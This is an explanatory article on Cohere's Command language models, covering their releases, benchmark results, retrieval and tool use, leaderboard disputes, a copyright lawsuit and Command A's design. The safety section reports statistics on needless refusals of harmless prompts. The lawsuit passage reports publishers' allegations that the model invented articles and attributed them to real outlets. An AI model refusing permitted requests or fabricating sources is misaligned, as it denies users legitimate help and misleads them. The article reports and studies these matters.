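# Cohere's Command language models: Command, Command R, Command R+, Command A and Command A+

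## The original Command: a model offered only as a hosted service

Command is a family of large language models, programs that read and produce text, which the Canadian company Cohere builds for businesses and governments. Cohere released the first Command in beta in November 2022 and the newest model, Command A+, in May 2026. Customers could use the first Command only as a paid service running on someone else's computers. In 2024 Cohere began publishing new models for download, at first only for non-commercial use. Command A+'s licence also allows commercial use.

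Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. The company sells mainly to public bodies and to firms in regulated industries such as banking, health care and energy. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written submission to the US Senate, Cohere distinguished itself from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as independent, meaning that it had not taken billions of dollars from a technology giant. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval.

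### Weights, tokens and renting a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts them gradually until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, study its inner workings or change its behaviour by training it further.

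The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. A window of 4,000 tokens holds roughly 3,000 English words, so the customer has to split a long contract or choose which parts to send.

A model trained only to continue text is awkward to use as an assistant. If asked for a product description of a kettle, it may produce a list of further writing assignments, because such lists are common on the web. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, a second round of training that teaches the model to carry out requests. It uses requests paired with good responses and often people's ratings of the model's answers.

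Customers rent a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends a prompt over the internet, and the host's servers run the model and send back the reply. The customer needs no expensive hardware and no specialists to maintain it. But the vendor decides which version of the model runs, when to change it and when to switch it off.

### From xlarge to Command

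Before Command, Cohere sold generative models in four sizes, named small, medium, large and xlarge. The first xlarge, numbered 20220301, could handle 1,024 tokens, according to Cohere's *Extremely Large (Beta) Release*. A later version could handle 2,048 and ran four times as fast, according to the change log in *Pricing Update and New Dashboard UI*. Cohere's *Model Sizing Update + Improvements* announced that from 2 December 2022 the company would serve only medium, for speed, and xlarge, for quality.

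Cohere introduced Command during this reorganisation. In *Current Model Upgrades + New Command Beta Model*, the company announced a new xlarge model and a beta called command-xlarge-20221108, which it described as "conditioned to respond well to single-statement commands". The number is a date, 8 November 2022. The public launch probably came a few days later, since Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) wrote in *Language Models are Changing AI* on 17 November that Cohere's newest models had become available within the past week. The matching names and dates suggest that Command was an instruction-tuned version of the new xlarge, though Cohere did not say so explicitly in the announcement. Some of the tuning data came from Surge AI, a company that sells human-written training material. Surge AI credits its data with "big lifts" in the model, but this is a supplier's account of its own product.

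By January 2023 Cohere was retraining Command every week and releasing the updated models under the name command-nightly. Cohere's *Command Model Nightly Available!* describes two sizes. The xlarge model performed better, while medium suited developers who needed quick replies, for instance in a chatbot. The medium version is almost certainly what Cohere later sold as Command Light, which the company called "almost as capable, but a lot faster". That name was in use by 13 November 2023, when Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added Command Light to Bedrock, its service for renting other companies' models, which already included Command (AWS, 2023).

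Cohere marketed Command for office work and trained it especially for summarising, copywriting, answering questions and extracting information from documents. It suggested using Command to draft emails and product descriptions, and to sort thousands of documents into categories by asking the same few questions about each. Both models had a context window of 4,000 tokens, about twice that of xlarge, and Cohere listed the longer window as one of Command's advantages over its base models.

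Figures of about 52 billion parameters for Command and 6 billion for Command Light circulate widely, but Cohere gives no size for either on its own model pages. The best source is Oracle, which hosted both models in its cloud and lists them in *Cohere Benchmarks* as "Cohere Command 52 B" and "Cohere Command Light 6 B". Stanford University researchers reported matching numbers, 52.4 billion for xlarge and 6.1 billion for medium, and their leaderboard later listed the same two figures for the Command beta. This agreement makes the sizes credible and supports the guess that Command was a tuned version of xlarge.

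### How Cohere's early models did in Stanford's tests

Cohere had published almost no test results for xlarge when Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models evaluated it. The center's benchmark, HELM, tested 30 models from 12 organisations on the same 16 core scenarios, including question answering, summarisation and the detection of toxic comments. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy and six other properties, including calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and robustness to typing errors. Every model received the same plain prompt, normally five worked examples followed by the question. The team ran each test three times with different examples because the choice of examples can change a score considerably.

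Liang and colleagues tested four Cohere models, with 410 million, 6.1 billion, 13.1 billion and 52.4 billion parameters. Command came out too late to be included. They compared each model with each of the others on every scenario and ranked the models by win rate, the share of these comparisons in which a model scored higher. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first for accuracy with a win rate of more than 90%, ahead of a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. Cohere's largest model, xlarge, came fourth or fifth, above BLOOM and J1-Jumbo, which were both more than three times its size. Cohere's three smaller models ranked below xlarge in order of size, and none won clearly more than half of its comparisons.

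It was also cheap to test. Cohere charged the same rate for all its models, so the full set of queries cost $1,743 for each one, compared with $9,337 for text-davinci-002.

Two of the top three models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, were instruction-tuned, and Cohere's xlarge was not. Anthropic's model was almost exactly the same size as xlarge. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that tuning let a model compete with others ten times as large. The models also differed in their training data and in much else, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning. Still, it gave Cohere good reason to expect that a tuned xlarge would rank higher.

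In March 2023, the Command beta rose to first place among 36 models on HELM, according to Analytics India Magazine, and Cohere advertised the result on its own site. Radical Ventures, an investor in Cohere, described the result as a tie with text-davinci-002. By either account, Command, with about 52 billion parameters, had caught up with the leader of the previous autumn. Ed Grefenstette, then Cohere's head of machine learning, called it a "nice marketing moment" and warned against assuming that Command was better than the models close behind it. He was right to be cautious, because a win rate depends on which models are compared, and HELM could rank only those its team could get access to. The first round excluded Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher for this reason.

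Nine months later, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested Command and Command Light for *HELM Lite*, a shorter set of tasks that added law, medicine and translation. GPT-4 came first overall. The team named the best model on six of the individual tests, and none was Cohere's. The method may explain part of any gap, because HELM Lite marked down correct answers in the wrong format, and the team wrote extra instructions about format for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 but not for Command. However, Command also ranked low in a later outside test. *Command*, a results page from the testing company Vals AI, shows that the model scored 68.8% on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. It placed 45th of 60 models, though by then it was competing with much newer systems.

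### What outsiders could not check

All of these tests relied on the text the model returned and, sometimes, its probabilities. Liang and colleagues could not find out whether a model had seen the test questions during training, which would inflate its score, because most developers had not disclosed their training data. Access to the weights would not have settled the matter, since weights contain no readable list of the training texts. It would, however, have let researchers study the model's internal workings and measure whatever the vendor's interface left out. Such measurements became more important over time, as many newer models no longer returned probabilities through their APIs and HELM Lite dropped the calibration tests as a result. The researchers also relied on vendors' goodwill to run the tests, and thanked Cohere among others for free credits.

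A more basic difficulty was that Cohere kept changing the model under test. The xlarge version that Stanford ranked dated from June 2022. Cohere withdrew it on 2 December, fifteen days after the results came out, and rerouted requests for it to the November version. Anyone who repeated the experiment after that, with the same prompts and model name, would have been testing a different model. The first Command beta lasted less than three months before Cohere redirected its users to the weekly version and closed off the original after 30 January 2023. Cohere's *Release Notes June 28th 2023 (Changelog)* (2023) announced in two sentences that a version with better coding, conversation and reasoning had replaced Command, and a similar notice followed in August.

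Cohere presented this as a benefit, and listed continuous improvement first among the reasons to choose Command. It is a benefit for a customer who wants better email drafts, but a bank that has spent months checking how a model handles its documents may see it differently, because an update that helps on average can still break a prompt that used to work. The frequent updates also limit the March 2023 ranking as evidence, since it describes one version of a service that Cohere was changing every week, and nobody outside the company can run that version again. Stanford did publish every prompt and reply, so the early models' answers can still be read.

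The service ended on 15 September 2025, nearly three years after the beta. In *Announcing Major Command Deprecations* (2025), Cohere withdrew support for Command and Command Light and pointed customers to newer models. It also shut down the older interface through which many customers had called Command, and it retired fine-tuning, which had let customers train a private variant on their own data. Existing variants became inaccessible. According to Oracle's *Cohere Command Light*, Oracle customers who had rented a dedicated cluster could keep a retired model running on it but could not start a new cluster.

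The same notice covered the first versions of Command R and Command R+, from spring 2024. The effect was milder for these models because Cohere had published their weights under a non-commercial licence, so people who had downloaded them could keep using them within its terms.

### The Command releases from 2022 to 2026

Cohere released Command R7B, the last model in the R line, on 13 December 2024, according to its *Announcing Command R7b* (2024). Command A followed on 13 March 2025, the date on the company's announcement as reprinted in AIwire's *Cohere Introduces Command A Model for Max Performance, Minimal Compute* (2025). Cohere released three specialised versions that summer, for images, step-by-step reasoning and translation. Its current model list gives the context windows of all these models. Command A+ is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the weights for each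 token. It uses 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters at a time, according to Cohere's *Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter*, a page of collected release notes. CC-BY-NC is a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use, and Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that permits it.

| Model | First release | Parameters | Context window (tokens) | Languages | Licence on the weights |
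|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | November 2022 (beta) | 52 billion (Command Light: 6 billion) | 4,000 | Unspecified | None; hosted only |
| Command R | March 2024 | 35 billion | 128,000 | 10 | CC-BY-NC |
| Command R+ | April 2024 | 104 billion | 128,000 | 10 | CC-BY-NC |
| Command R7B | 13 December 2024 | 7 billion | 128,000 | 23 | CC-BY-NC |
| Command A | 13 March 2025 | 111 billion | 256,000 | 23 | CC-BY-NC |
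| Command A Vision | July 2025 | 112 billion | 128,000 | 6 | CC-BY-NC |
| Command A Reasoning | August 2025 | 111 billion | 256,000 | 23 | CC-BY-NC |
| Command A Translate | August 2025 | 111 billion | 8,000 | 23 | CC-BY-NC |
| Command A+ | 20 May 2026 | 218 billion, 25 billion active | 128,000 | 48 | Apache 2.0 |

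## Command R and Command R+: retrieval, tool use and a high leaderboard rank

Cohere released Command R, with 35 billion parameters, on 11 March 2024 and Command R+, with 104 billion, on 4 April. It built both for office work, specifically for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and tool use. In RAG, the model answers from documents fetched for the question instead of from its weights alone. In tool use, it writes instructions for other programs and continues from their results.

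Their context window is 32 times that of the first Command, which leaves room for long documents. Cohere's *Command-R* (2024) set the price of Command R at $0.50 per million tokens of input, half the price of Command. R+ cost $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Who Needs OpenAI's GPT-4?*

### How the models answer from documents

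Suppose a wholesaler sells espresso machines to cafés. One customer, Harbour Café, wants to return a machine it has opened. An employee asks the wholesaler's assistant whether that is possible and what it would cost the café. The answer is in the wholesaler's rules, which no public model was trained on.

The model first turns the question into search queries, which here might be "return period for machines" and "fee for opened machines". In a Cohere tutorial on RAG, a message with two questions produces two queries, and "What is 2 + 2" produces none.

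Search software then looks for matching passages. Cohere sells a separate model for this, Embed, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software can then find a passage about "sending goods back" for a query about returns. A second model, Rerank, rescores and reorders the best matches. In the tutorial, a new employee asks how to get to know teammates. Rerank moves a notice about Slack channels from third place to first, debatably ranking it above one about monthly outings.

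Say that two passages survive this selection. Passage 0 gives customers 60 days from delivery to return a machine, and passage 1 sets a 15% fee for opened ones. The software adds both to the prompt. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, recommends passages of about 100 to 400 words in its description of R+. By default the model then writes four things in order:

1. the numbers of the passages that are relevant
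2. the numbers of those it will cite
3. a plain answer, here that Harbour Café can return the machine within 60 days of delivery, less a 15% fee
4. the same answer with markers around each fact, tying "within 60 days of delivery" to passage 0 and "a 15% fee" to passage 1

The customer's software can turn the markers into links, so the employee can check the rule before calling the café. A faster mode skips the plain answer and writes the marked version directly, which saves tokens but makes the citations somewhat less accurate. In both modes, the model generates the markers as it does the rest of its text, so a citation can point to a passage that does not support the claim. If the search misses the page about fees, the answer will probably leave out the fee.

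### How the models use tools

The employee now asks the assistant to arrange the return. For this the model needs the order record and a way to register the return, so the wholesaler's developers give it a list of tools that describes each tool and its required inputs. The model can use a tool only by writing a call in a fixed format, which the developers' software carries out before sending back the result.

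Cohere's *Multi-step Tool Use (Agents)* describes a loop of action, observation and reflection. In the example, it might run like this:

1. The model writes a plan: find the order, work out the refund, register the return.
2. It calls the order system, which reports that the machine cost $4,000 and arrived three weeks ago.
3. The return is within the 60 days, and the 15% fee comes to $600. The model calls the returns system with a refund of $3,400.
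4. The returns system rejects the call because the serial number is missing. The model looks up the number in the order system and tries again.
5. The second attempt succeeds, and the model tells the employee that the return is registered.

Cohere also offers a single-step form, in which the model can request several calls at once but cannot use the result of one in the next. This form would not work for the refund, which depends on the price in the order record. Cohere introduced the multi-step form with R+, along with the ability to try again after a tool fails. It also trained the model to recognise a "directly_answer" option for messages that need no tool, such as a greeting.

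### Cohere's launch tests

Cohere ran its own tests of these abilities. *Cohere Introduces Command R+* (Gomez, 2024) explains how the tests worked, and *Command R+*, by the Cohere researcher Sebastian Ruder (2024), summarises the results.

Cohere tested citations internally, using 250 documents and summarisation requests that it kept private. Human raters compared answers from different models and judged fluency, citation quality and general usefulness together. R+ used its built-in citation feature. Cohere gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet worked examples to imitate, and had GPT-4 write a summary first and insert citations afterwards. Ruder reports that R+ beat GPT-4 Turbo on "citation fidelity", but the raters' combined grade cannot show that, because R+ may have won on fluency instead.

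Cohere used public questions for the other tests. Multi-hop questions require a model to find one fact before it can look for the next. For example, to name the mayor of Ontario's capital, it must first find out that the capital is Toronto. Cohere took such questions from three collections, HotpotQA, Bamboogle and StrategyQA, and gave every model the same search tools. StrategyQA has yes-or-no answers. For the other two, three language models from different companies voted on whether each answer was correct, and people checked a sample of one thousand. One of the three was Cohere's own Command R, which the other two could outvote. R+ scored higher than Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral Large, which Ruder describes as being the same price.

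R+ beat GPT-4 Turbo on two public benchmarks of tool use. Microsoft's ToolTalk checks whether a model makes all the necessary calls in a conversation and avoids any with unwanted side effects, such as issuing an unrequested refund. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests calls made in a single turn. Cohere first corrected errors in the Berkeley test, which raised every model's score, so Cohere's figures are not comparable with those on Berkeley's own leaderboard. Ruder calls R+ "competitive" with GPT-4 Turbo in translation, which was tested on nine languages in one public collection and three in another.

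Cohere also compared tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI's tokenizer produced 1.67 times as many tokens as Cohere's for the same Japanese text. Customers pay by the token, so at equal prices that text would cost 40% less to process with Cohere. Gomez advertises savings of up to 57%, which would require a competing tokenizer to produce about 2.3 times as many tokens. The token counts are the easiest of the launch claims to check, because anyone can download Cohere's tokenizer along with the weights.

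On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, R+ averaged 74.6. DBRX, an open-weight model from the American company Databricks, averaged 74.5, and Command R averaged 68.5. Cohere Labs pointed out that these tests measure neither RAG nor tool use. Outsiders had little other technical information about R+. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no paper describing the model or its architecture.

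### The August 2024 update

Cohere replaced both models on its paid service with new versions in August. According to Cohere's *Command models get an August refresh* (2024), each new version produced about 50% more text in the same time, and the new Command R needed half as much hardware. The new Command R was also slightly smaller, at 32 billion parameters according to Modular's *C4AI Command R 08-2024*. Cohere cut the price of Command R to $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and the price of R+ to $2.50 and $10.

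The new versions were better at judging whether a question needed a tool, and they declined questions they could not answer. Cohere also added safety modes, which let a business choose how cautious the model was. The strict mode avoided all sensitive topics. The default mode, called contextual, allowed more in settings such as fiction or teaching but still rejected harmful or illegal suggestions. Customers could turn the modes off, but not the protections against the worst content, such as material that endangers children.

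### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Command R+ owed much of its reputation to Chatbot Arena, a public website then run by the research organisation LMSYS. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the site chooses the pairings.

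A simple count of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. The difference between two models' numbers determines how often one should beat the other. A computer searches for the set of numbers that best fits all the recorded votes. The site displays the results on the scale of Elo ratings, familiar from chess, where a model with a lead of *d* points has an expected win rate of

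1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error, which the method of Chiang and colleagues takes into account in the ranking. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose error ranges lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

### Sixth place in April 2024

On 9 April 2024, five days after its release, Command R+ ranked sixth on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Willison (2024), in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena*, called it the highest-ranked non-proprietary model. The Arena's announcement, which Analytics India Magazine quotes, ranked it level with GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, after more than 13,000 votes. Ruder wrote that researchers had never before had access to the weights of a model so close to GPT-4.

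An undated comparison by the software company Lunary lists R+ at 1189 points and GPT-4-0314 at 1186, which supports calling them "level". Under the Elo formula, a three-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−3/400)), or about 50.4%. Over 13,000 votes without ties, that is about 56 more wins than an even split would give. Chance alone typically moves the count by about as much, so the three-point lead is not evidence that users preferred R+.

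R+ led the open-weight models for about ten days. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April, and Virtualization Review (2024) reported a day later that it had entered the leaderboard tied for fifth. By 8 May, after more than 50,000 votes, its 70-billion-parameter version had risen to the top of the English-language ranking, according to LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024).

The ranking was good evidence that people liked R+ as a general chatbot. Voters did not know which model they were judging. They also wrote their own prompts, so a developer could not train on the answers in advance. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgments.

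The leaderboard rank was much weaker evidence about the work Cohere had designed R+ to do. In the data Chiang and colleagues describe, prompts averaged 95 tokens, conversations averaged 1.3 turns and 77% of conversations were in English. Few of these votes can have tested whether a model cites a long contract correctly. Ruder warned that confident but false answers could fool voters. Tone matters too. When LMSYS examined Llama 3's results, it found friendly, conversational answers more often in the contests that Llama 3 won. It also found that Llama 3's win rate against the top models fell as the prompts became harder.

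### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

A year later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused the Arena of favouring large companies. It analysed records of two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere or Cohere Labs, and Cohere had its own models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and says the study began after the team noticed one of its models appearing less often than proprietary ones.

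The main complaint was that developers could privately test several unreleased variants under false names, see how they scored and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, the team counted 27 such variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

To measure the benefit, the team entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. A developer could still benefit from such chance differences by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Aya Vision model scored 1097 and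 1059, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

The paper also simulates the same strategy, but its figures conflict. In one passage, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in another, testing twenty raises it by about 50. The experiments with real models are more reliable, although there were only two.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A developer can train on the prompts it collects. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.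 This seems to conflict with the policy LMSYS (2024) had published, in which it promised to make the selection of models public.

The Arena's operators replied publicly within days. They said every developer was welcome to submit more models, and it was not unfair if one chose to run more tests than another. They objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so a higher score there does not prove that human voters would prefer the model. They also said open models accounted for 40.9% of the Arena's data, not the 8.8% they attributed to the paper. Most of that difference is due to definitions, because the paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%.

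The Arena's operators were right about ArenaHard. Their defence of private testing is less convincing, because the offer was not equally open to developers who didn't know about it. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only by asking in November 2024. Rating each released model only on new votes would remove part of the advantage, since a lucky score would not carry over. But a developer would still benefit from having used the tests to find the variant voters really liked best.

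None of this suggests that Cohere inflated the rank of R+. The paper records four private variants from Cohere in early 2025 as part of its experiments and states that the company had tested none before, though this is Cohere's own account. If competitors were already testing privately in April 2024, sixth place may have understated how R+ compared with them, but the paper's counts begin only in January 2025.

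### The publishers' lawsuit

In February 2025, fourteen publishers, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Forbes, sued Cohere for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. They alleged that Cohere had copied their articles without permission to train its models. They also alleged that when Command searched for documents, it reproduced whole articles or long extracts, and wrote summaries so detailed that readers had no need to visit the publisher's site. With search turned off, they said, it sometimes invented articles and attributed them to real publications, which they claimed infringed their trademarks.

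Cohere called the suit "misguided and frivolous". In May 2025 it asked the court to dismiss part of the case, but not the claims about training or word-for-word copies. It argued that the publishers had written prompts designed to produce infringing answers and had not identified any real customer who had done the same. It also argued that the summaries mostly repeated facts, which copyright does not protect.

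Judge Colleen McMahon rejected it in November 2025. She found that the publishers had plausibly alleged that some summaries copied their wording and structure as well as their facts. She also let the trademark claims proceed. The ruling did not decide whether Cohere had broken the law.

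## Command A and Command A+: how they were built and tested

Cohere released Command A in March 2025 as the successor to R+, at the same price as the updated R+. According to Cohere's documentation page, *Command A*, the new model processes two and a half times as much text in the same time. A month later, the company published a long technical report, *Command A* (2025), explaining how it built the model. Cohere ran many of the tests in the report itself.

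### Fitting the model on two GPUs

Cohere designed Command A to run on two GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, so that customers could afford to run it on their own premises. The main limit is memory. Cohere names two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100, which offer up to 80 GB each, so a pair holds up to 160 GB. Command A's 111 billion weights take 222 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, which is too much to fit. At 8 bits they take 111 GB, leaving 49 GB for everything else, including the model's record of the text so far. Running on two GPUs therefore depends on quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely.

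Each attention layer of the model calculates how much every earlier token matters to the current one. To avoid repeating work, the software stores a set of numbers for each earlier token in each layer. These stored numbers, called the key-value cache, can become very large. With full attention, where every layer covers the whole text, a text of 256,000 tokens needs 32 times as much cache as one of 8,000.

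Command A uses full attention in only one layer out of four. The other three use sliding-window attention, which covers a fixed number of the most recent tokens, so the software can discard older entries. The full-attention layers can still reach back to the first page. For a text of *n* tokens and a window of *k* tokens, the average layer stores

(*n* + 3*k*) / 4

tokens instead of *n*. Cohere does not give the length of the window. It does say that Command A's cache is 75% as large as that of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for a text of 8,000 tokens and 32.9% as large for one of 128,000, and those two figures fit a window of 4,096. With that window, the average layer stores about 67,000 tokens of a 256,000-token text, or 26% of what full attention would need. Processing the text also takes less calculation, because three quarters of the layers make far fewer comparisons.

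Command A could still handle long texts despite the saving. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long input, it scored 97.2 at 4,000 tokens, 90.0 at 128,000 and 84.6 at 256,000. The updated R+ scored 64.6 at 128,000, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 91.6 at 256,000.

### Training experts and merging them

Cohere turned the base model, which could only continue text, into Command A in six steps:

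1. It trained an instruct model to follow requests.
2. It made six copies of the instruct model and trained each as an expert in one area: code, safety, RAG, mathematics, languages, or general work with long texts. At this stage the experts learned by imitating good answers.
3. It merged the six experts into one model.
4. It trained six new experts from the merged model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program's score depended partly on how many automatic tests it passed. For safety and languages, Cohere used pairs of better and worse answers.
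5. It merged these six experts.
6. It polished the result to suit human preferences.

Merging is a weighted average:

merged weights = *w*₁ × expert 1 + *w*₂ × expert 2 + … + *w*₆ × expert 6

Here each *w* is the share given to one expert, and the shares add up to 1. For example, with just two experts, a weight might be 0.2 in the code expert and 0.6 in the safety expert. If the code expert has a share of 0.7 and the safety expert 0.3, the merged weight is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. Merging repeats this calculation for all 111 billion weights. The merged model is the same size as one expert, so it takes no more compute to run.

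Cohere chose the shares by trial and error. Giving an expert a larger share usually improved the model in that expert's area, but the damage elsewhere was harder to predict. The averaging was quick, but testing each candidate was slow because Cohere tracked about 500 measures.

Cohere found that consistency between experts mattered more than the peak score of each one. It left out one expert at a time and found cases where an expert was harming the others' abilities. Small differences in the style or formatting of the training data could cause this, and the best mathematics models sometimes made the merged model worse. To address this, Cohere started every expert from a shared model and added some material from other areas to each expert's training.

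On average, the merged model scored 1.8% lower than the experts, with the largest drop in code. Cohere's code expert correctly translated 64.6% of test programs from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python, while the finished Command A translated 55.7%. The results show that merging loses little, but they don't show that it beats the usual method of training one model on all the same data, because Cohere does not compare the two. Merging has the practical advantage that six teams can work at the same time.

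In the polishing phase, the model generated four answers to each prompt, and Cohere trained Command A on the one that scored highest on a reward model trained to predict human preferences. Cohere then alternated between training on fixed pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on newly generated ones, until human ratings stopped improving. In blind comparisons with GPT-4o, the model's win rate rose from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. The raters judged style as well as accuracy, so the programs may not have improved as much as the win rate on code.

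### Safety training

Cohere's safety training covers five areas: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and sexual content. The rules depend on who deploys the model. In what Cohere calls the default setting, someone else runs the model, for example from the downloaded weights, and Cohere cannot control its instructions. In this setting, the model should give factual information about these subjects but produce nothing that encourages or enables harm.

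In the enterprise setting, Cohere deploys the model for a customer, who can choose between the two safety modes introduced in 2024. Contextual mode follows similar rules to the default setting but allows sexual content. A newspaper might need it for editing crime reports. Strict mode rules out all five subjects and profanity, and could be used for a shop's customer-service assistant.

A model trained mainly on examples of refusal starts to refuse harmless requests too. Cohere therefore added requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. It found that training the model to imitate good answers made it safer more efficiently, while training on pairs of answers was crucial for limiting needless refusals. The safety expert's second round of training combined the two methods in equal parts. Polishing had the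 largest effect on whether the model answered both safely and helpfully.

Cohere tested the default setting with prompts meant to draw out harmful content, and used a language model to judge the answers. It reports that 70.4% of Command A's answers were safe, compared with 30.2% for the updated R+. Command A ranked third among nine large models, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 80.0% and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B at 71.4%. Cohere describes these totals as simple averages of the five areas, but its own figures for the areas average 73.9% for Command A and 90.7% for Claude. By those averages, Command A is still third, but about 17 points behind Claude instead of 10.

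Command A's safety also varied widely by topic, which the average does not show. Its answers were safe 89.7% of the time on violence and hate but only 61.2% of the time on self-harm, where Claude scored 90.4%.

Cohere puts more emphasis on a head-to-head test in which Claude beat Command A only 26.4% of the time. A panel of language models judged the answers and, when both were equally safe, chose the better-written or more useful one. Claude often refused without going into specifics, which counted against it. The test is a reasonable measure of which answer a customer would prefer, but a poor guide to which model is safer.

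The evidence on needless refusals is mixed. On XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, Command A refused 1.1%, compared with 3.6% for Claude and 5.6% for GPT-4o. On Cohere's own set, Command A refused 7.1% and Claude refused 4.1%. Cohere built that set by looking for weaknesses in the updated R+, so it was probably harder for Cohere's models than for others. In strict mode, Command A's accuracy in deciding whether to answer or refuse was 87.5%, compared with 70.0% for the updated R+ and 89.6% for Claude.

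### Strengths and weaknesses

These scores are from Cohere's report. DeepSeek V3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Test | Task | Command A | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatRAGBench | Answering from documents in a conversation | 72.9 | 66.6 | 40.3 |
| Taubench retail, one try | Customer service with tools | 60.0 | 60.6 | 54.8 |
| Taubench retail, four successes in four tries | The same, done reliably | 40.4 | 37.7 | 30.4 |
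| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Calling tools correctly | 63.8 | 72.1 | 58.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80.0 | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 85.5 | 85.7 or 89.2 | 88.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 50.8 | 46.0 or 53.6 | 59.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 26.8 | Not given | 42.0 |

Command A did well at the office work Cohere had built it for. In Taubench, which resembles the Harbour Café example, the model has to use a shop's database to help a simulated customer, for instance with a return. Command A completed 60.0% of the retail tasks on one try, but its chance of completing the same task four times out of four was 40.4%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been 13% (0.6⁴), so the model must have handled some tasks reliably and failed others repeatedly. For a business, 40.4% is the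 more useful figure, because customers keep making the same kinds of request.

Command A was weak at repairing software, scoring below all five outside models in Cohere's comparison on SWE-Bench Verified. DeepSeek V3's published score was 42.0, and it scored 45.8 when Cohere ran the test. Cohere says it had not trained Command A for this kind of work.

Cohere reports two MMLU scores for GPT-4o, 85.7 in its opening summary and 89.2 in its detailed results, and does not explain the difference. GPT-4o's GPQA score also differs between the two sections. Cohere probably combined results from different versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated several times, or from different test set-ups. Depending on which score is used, Command A is either level with GPT-4o or nearly four points behind on MMLU, and either ahead or behind on GPQA.

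Some evidence comes from outside Cohere. The tool-calling scores are from Berkeley's leaderboard, where Command A did poorly on tasks that took several turns of conversation, scoring 25.5 compared with 47.6 for GPT-4o. Design for Online's *Cohere*, a page that collects test results, lists an independent GPQA Diamond score of 52.7 for Command A, slightly above Cohere's own figure.

### Command R7B and the specialised versions

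The technical report also covers Command R7B, a small model from December 2024 that shares much of Command A's design. It scored 59.1 on MATH, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 51.9, but trailed it on MMLU by 65.2 to 71.1. It scored only 5.0 on tool tasks that took several turns.

The three later variants of Command A, for images, reasoning and translation, were separate models. A customer who needed all three abilities had to run several models, each with more than 100 billion parameters.

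### Command A+: one larger model, partly active

Command A+ combines these abilities in one model and supports 48 languages, up from 23. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) says the design grew out of a year of work with customers on North, the company's workspace for AI agents.

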